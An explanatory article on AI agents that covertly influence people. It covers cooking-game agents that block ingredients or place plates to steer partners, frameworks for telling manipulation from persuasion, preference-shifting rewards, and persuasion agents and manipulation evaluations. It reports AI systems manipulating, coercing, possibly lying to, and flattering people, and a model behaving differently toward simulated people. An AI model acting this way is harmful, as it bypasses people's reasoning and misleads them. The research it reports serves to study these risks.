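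*Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)* (Mun, Golchoubian et al., 2026) found that that unpredictability narrows safety margins and makes people trust the car less. Its controller has an adjustable weight that trades influence against trust. The controller is designed to keep drivers from thinking the car will always yield, while limiting erratic behavior. In repeated lane merges, it performed about as well as controllers that rely on unpredictability, and users trusted it significantly more.

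Unpredictability makes more sense when drivers compete for the road than when cooks work together in a kitchen. A cook who learned that a blocked path means "use tomatoes" could help the team more with each game, so the agent's influence might grow as it became easier to predict. Testing this would require the same pairs to play together many times, and might also require a different encoder, because four recent states can't show how a partner's response to blocking has changed since an earlier game.

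## Telling acceptable influence from manipulation

Outside the cooking game, an agent's reward can differ from a person's interests. Even when the two match, the person may object to how the agent influences their behavior.

An agent's influence can help people because the agent often knows things they don't. In their ethical statement, Hong and colleagues suggest that agents could act as implicit coaches, helping people find better strategies. Emma Brunskill, a Stanford computer scientist who did not take part in the study, similarly suggested to Science News Explores that data from health apps could be used to nudge people toward their goals. This example is appealing because the person has already chosen the goal and needs help only in reaching it.

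The same ability is dangerous in an agent that is wrong about what people value or about the state of the world. Hong and colleagues give the example of recommender systems, which choose what people see online and can waste their time or polarize them. Brunskill likewise worried about systems that get people to buy more or watch more TV. Hong and colleagues call "proper uncertainty" a crucial next step.

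Their current agents can't represent doubt about the reward. CQL discourages actions that the recordings don't support, but it takes the reward as given. If someone relabeled the recordings with the wrong bonus, the agent would steer people toward the wrong soup just as confidently. Suppose blocking the onions gains 20 points if tomatoes earn double and loses 10 if they don't. An agent that could represent its doubt would block them only if it put the chance of the bonus above one third.

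Micah Carroll, who led the 2019 study that introduced the game but did not work on this one, told Science News Explores that blocking a partner may be fine in a video game, but an AI blocking people's access to other places or information could be dangerous, even if it was trying to help. He also said that people don't yet have good ways to tell an AI which kinds of influence they accept. For example, someone might be happy for it to argue for a strategy but not to force them to follow it. More certainty about the bonus wouldn't solve this problem.

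### Four questions about the plate and the onions

Manipulation has no agreed definition. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, found that existing definitions depend on incentives, intent, covertness and harm. Each suggests a question to ask about the cooking agents.

An agent has an incentive to influence a person if changing what the person does increases the agent's reward during training. Both tricks meet this definition, because the extra points come through the partner's choices. Hong and colleagues also paired their agents with a scripted partner that always fetched onions, and all the agents scored about the same. So the better agent's lead depended on having a partner who could change, although a partner who never varies also gives the agents little to adapt to.

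A system's incentive to influence people is, by itself, a poor reason to object to the system. Carroll and colleagues point out that a program for ordering math exercises has an incentive to change students' beliefs, and would be useless if it didn't change them.

One criterion is whether the agent acts in order to bring about the change. Carroll and colleagues use "intent" to mean a reasoning or planning process about how a behavior affects an objective, without implying anything about minds. Under one definition they discuss, an agent intends an action if it had alternatives and expected none of them to do better. A CQL agent always picks the action with the highest Q-value, so all its actions meet a loose version of this definition. But the definition refers to the agent's model of the world, and a Q-network has no explicit model to inspect.

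A more practical test is to change the consequences and see whether the behavior changes. The blocking agent stops once its partner turns away from the onions. To test the plate-passing, researchers could retrain the agent on recordings in which people ignore nearby plates. If it no longer passed plates, that would be good evidence that it had passed them because of their effect on people.

Whether the person knows what the agent is doing is a better test for separating the two tricks. Carroll and colleagues argue that when someone knows about the influence, it is persuasion if they meaningfully assent to it and coercion if they don't. Manipulation probably has to be at least partly covert.

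Passing the plate is partly covert, because the partner can see the plate and is free to ignore it but doesn't know about the bonus or why the plate is there. A cook standing in front of the onions is hard to miss, though the partner may take it for clumsiness. If the partner realizes that the blocking is deliberate and objects, it looks more like coercion, which one definition describes as reducing someone's acceptable choices to a single option. With the onions out of reach, tomatoes are the only ingredient left. Blocking may therefore be unacceptable even if it isn't manipulation.

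Judged by average scores, the influence did not leave partners worse off than they would have been otherwise. But partners may care about more than points, and one may have found being blocked irritating enough to outweigh a better score. The answer also depends on the comparison, since a partner might have done better still with an agent that helped in some other way. Some people also consider it harmful to bypass a person's judgment even when the outcome is good. Carroll and colleagues mention organ donation forms, where making donation the default greatly increases registrations, partly through inertia.

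The study shows that teams scored more and gives examples of how the agents played. It doesn't report whether partners noticed the influence, minded it, or would have agreed to it beforehand, so we can't say how covert the influence was or be confident that it was harmless.

Researchers could ask the partners whether the agent changed their behavior, but Carroll and colleagues warn that such questions can predispose people to say yes. One solution would be to also ask people who had played with a behavior cloning agent, and to count only the difference between the two groups as evidence that people had noticed the influence.

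### If the agent could state the rule

If the agent could also send a message saying that soups the partner delivers earn double, the partner could decide what to do, and the influence would no longer be covert. The message would probably also work better, because a partner who knows the rule can deliver every soup without waiting for a hint. It would be hard to defend an agent that could send this message but still relied on where it placed plates to influence the partner.

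Blocking would also look worse if the partner had heard that tomatoes earn double and still walked toward the onions, because the agent would be overriding the partner's choice.

Indirect influence could still be useful when there is no time to explain, as in traffic, or when someone knows what they should do but habitually fails to do it. In the second case, the person can often consent in advance. Carroll and colleagues give the example of someone asking a recommender system to influence them to learn more mathematics.

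But an agent that could talk might still lie. If its only objective were points, it would learn to send whichever message earned the most. For example, if falsely telling people that the onions had run out got more tomatoes into the pot than explaining the bonus, training would favor the false message.

### When influence changes what a person wants

In Overcooked, the partner presumably wants a high score both before and after the agent blocks the onions. The blocking changes their plan, and the score can be used to judge both the old plan and the new one. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) consider cases without such a fixed standard in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. Anca Dragan is an author of both this paper and the Overcooked study.

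In one of their examples, Alice asks an AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. She then asks it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. If the assistant was trained to maximize her future satisfaction, it may have learned that soothing her health worries works better than encouraging good habits. Alice would then be truly satisfied with a result that would have horrified her at the start.

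Carroll and colleagues write $\theta$ for a person's cognitive state, which includes their preferences, beliefs and emotions. The reward function $R_\theta$ depends on this state, so the same event can be good according to one $\theta$ and bad according to another. Because the agent's actions can change $\theta$, its designers have to decide which version of the person does the judging. Write $r_t(\theta)$ for the reward that $R_\theta$ gives to what happens at timestep $t$. Over $H$ timesteps, three natural choices are

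$$U_{\text{initial}} = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} r_t(\theta_0), \qquad U_{\text{real-time}} = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} r_t(\theta_t), \qquad U_{\text{final}} = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} r_t(\theta_H)$$

The first uses the person's original preferences throughout, the second uses whatever they prefer at each moment, and the third uses the preferences they end up with.

Suppose a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob originally rates being shown one at −100, but seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who rates it at +100. Let doing nothing be worth 0 to the original Bob. If the system shows him conspiracy theories three times in a row, the total is

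- −300 by his initial preferences,
- −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 by his real-time preferences, and
- 300 by his final preferences.

Doing nothing leaves Bob unchanged and scores 0 on all three measures. A system trained on the second or third will therefore convert him, and one trained on the first will leave him alone.

The first measure seems right here, but it also has problems. If Bob had been a conspiracy theorist when the system learned his preferences, the system would keep showing him conspiracy theories and try to persuade him again if he stopped believing them. A therapy chatbot that treated a patient's initial preferences as final could reinforce unhealthy ways of thinking.

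The numbers don't determine which measure to use. Carroll and colleagues note that the influence can seem desirable when the same mathematical structure comes with a different story. If the system were giving piano lessons to a child who hated them at first and later loved them, many people would side with the later preferences.

Existing training methods implicitly determine which preferences count. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained with reinforcement learning are closest to using real-time preferences, because they count each click as it happens. Training language models on human ratings is often closer to using final preferences, because people rate a response after reading it. A model can therefore get higher ratings by flattering them or hiding information.

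Shortening the agent's planning horizon helps with only some kinds of influence. Judged by real-time preferences, converting Bob is no better than leaving him alone over two timesteps and becomes better at the third, so a system that looked only one step ahead wouldn't do it. But clickbait brings an immediate reward and loses people's trust later, so a system that looks further ahead has more reason to avoid it.

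Carroll and colleagues compared eight rules for deciding whose preferences should count, and found that each either risked undesirable influence or was impractically cautious. One cautious rule allows a policy only if every version of the person the system could bring about likes it at least as much as the system doing nothing. The rule would allow passing a plate if every version of the partner cared only about points, but in Bob's case the only policy it would allow is doing nothing.

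Their framework also cannot directly express which changes people would accept to their own preferences. Carroll told Science News Explores that something close to this was missing. Still, the paper is cautiously optimistic, because people help each other acceptably without a theory that settles such cases.

### From cooking to conversation

Hong and colleagues named dialogue as a more realistic setting in which to test their findings. Three of them, with a fourth co-author, worked on dialogue in *Interactive Dialogue Agents via Reinforcement Learning on Hindsight Regenerations* (Hong, Lin and colleagues, 2024). Recorded conversations may not contain the pieces of a good strategy, so their method generates new ones. A language model reads a finished conversation and suggests what the agent should have said at various points. A second model then writes how the conversation might have continued,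 and offline RL trains an agent on the old and new conversations together. The paper reports that the agent greatly outperformed existing ones in a study with real users, which covered mental health support and charity appeals.

In *Planning without Search*, Hong, Dragan and Levine (2025) kept the charity task but left the language model unchanged. They trained a small value function on 2,500 recorded conversations to estimate how likely a proposed strategy is to lead to a given outcome. During a conversation, GPT-4 proposes a strategy and generates two good and two bad outcomes that might follow. The value function estimates the probability of each, and GPT-4 can then revise its strategy.

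In one example, a donor says that donations are a waste of money, and GPT-4 plans to describe the charity's accomplishments. The value function estimates an 11 percent chance that this will intrigue the donor and a 58 percent chance that the donor will remain unconvinced. GPT-4 then revises the plan to address the skepticism with financial accountability reports or third-party endorsements.

With this method, donations averaged $0.87 out of a possible $2. GPT-4 with a standard prompting method got $0.54, and the best method that searched through simulated conversations got $0.78. The average in the training data was $0.21, but the older GPT-3.5 had produced those conversations, so part of that gap comes from using a better model, and $0.54 is a fairer comparison. When the researchers replaced the predicted outcomes with a single estimate of success, donations fell to $0.53.

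GPT-3.5 simulated the donors, with instructions to be skeptical of charities, so no real person donated anything. The paper says that superhuman persuasion could be used for harm and that the work offers no way to prevent this.

Brunskill had suggested charity as a good use of influence, and a donor who knows they are talking to a fundraiser knows that it wants a donation. But the value function estimates only whether a strategy will work. Sharing an accountability report is honest persuasion if the report exists, and a lie if GPT-4 made it up. If both convinced the donor equally well, the value function would not rate the honest one higher.

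### Measuring tactics separately from their effect

A Google DeepMind team measured both with real people. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) ran nine studies with 10,101 participants in the UK, the US and India. The studies covered public policy, investments and health supplements. The team defines manipulation as influence that circumvents or undermines a person's ability to reason, and treats it as a harm in itself, whether or not it works.

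Participants first gave their view on a scale from 0 to 100. A third then read information cards that favored one side. The others talked with the language model Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of moving them toward one side. In one version, the researchers told the model to use specific manipulative tactics. In the other, they gave it only the goal and told it not to deceive anyone. Afterward, participants gave their view again and had chances to act on it, such as by signing a petition or giving up part of their bonus payment.

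Another AI model checked the public policy conversations for eight tactics, including appeals to fear or guilt and false urgency. It found at least one in 30.3 percent of responses when the instructions called for manipulation, and in 8.8 percent when they didn't. These rates are approximate because that model was about 95 percent accurate on clear examples but only 57 percent accurate on a set chosen to include difficult cases.

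The table gives the share of people who switched sides, among those who started on the side opposite the one the cards or the model favored.

| Topic | Read cards | Model had only a goal | Model told to manipulate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Investments | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Health supplements | 46% | 41% | 55% |

On public policy, the model used manipulative tactics at more than three times the rate when told to manipulate, but the instruction made no significant difference to how many people switched. Switching followed the same pattern on investments. On health, however, the model changed more minds than the cards did only when it was told to manipulate. Results also differed between countries, especially between India and the other two.

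Some tactics may backfire. People were less likely to move toward the model's side when it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to do so when it maligned other groups or cast doubt on people's sources of information. These are only correlations, and the model may have appealed to fear and guilt when someone was already resisting.

The table measures persuasion of every kind. Someone who switched may have heard a good argument, and a conversation may hold people's attention better than a set of cards. The size of the effect therefore doesn't show whether the model manipulated people. The same is true of scores in Overcooked. The plate-passing agent is most like the model that had only a goal, since it hides its aim but uses no obviously manipulative tactic. To judge it, researchers would need to record how it influences people as well as how many points it gains.

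Akbulut and colleagues also give reason to be cautious about simulated donors. When language models played the participants, the rates of manipulative tactics rose to 64.5 percent with instructions to manipulate and 22.3 percent without. The team attributes the increase mainly to differences in how real and simulated people interact with the model, though the team was also able to prompt the model more aggressively when no real person was involved. If an agent behaves differently toward simulated people, tests like the one with GPT-3.5 donors may give inaccurate results about both its tactics and its success.
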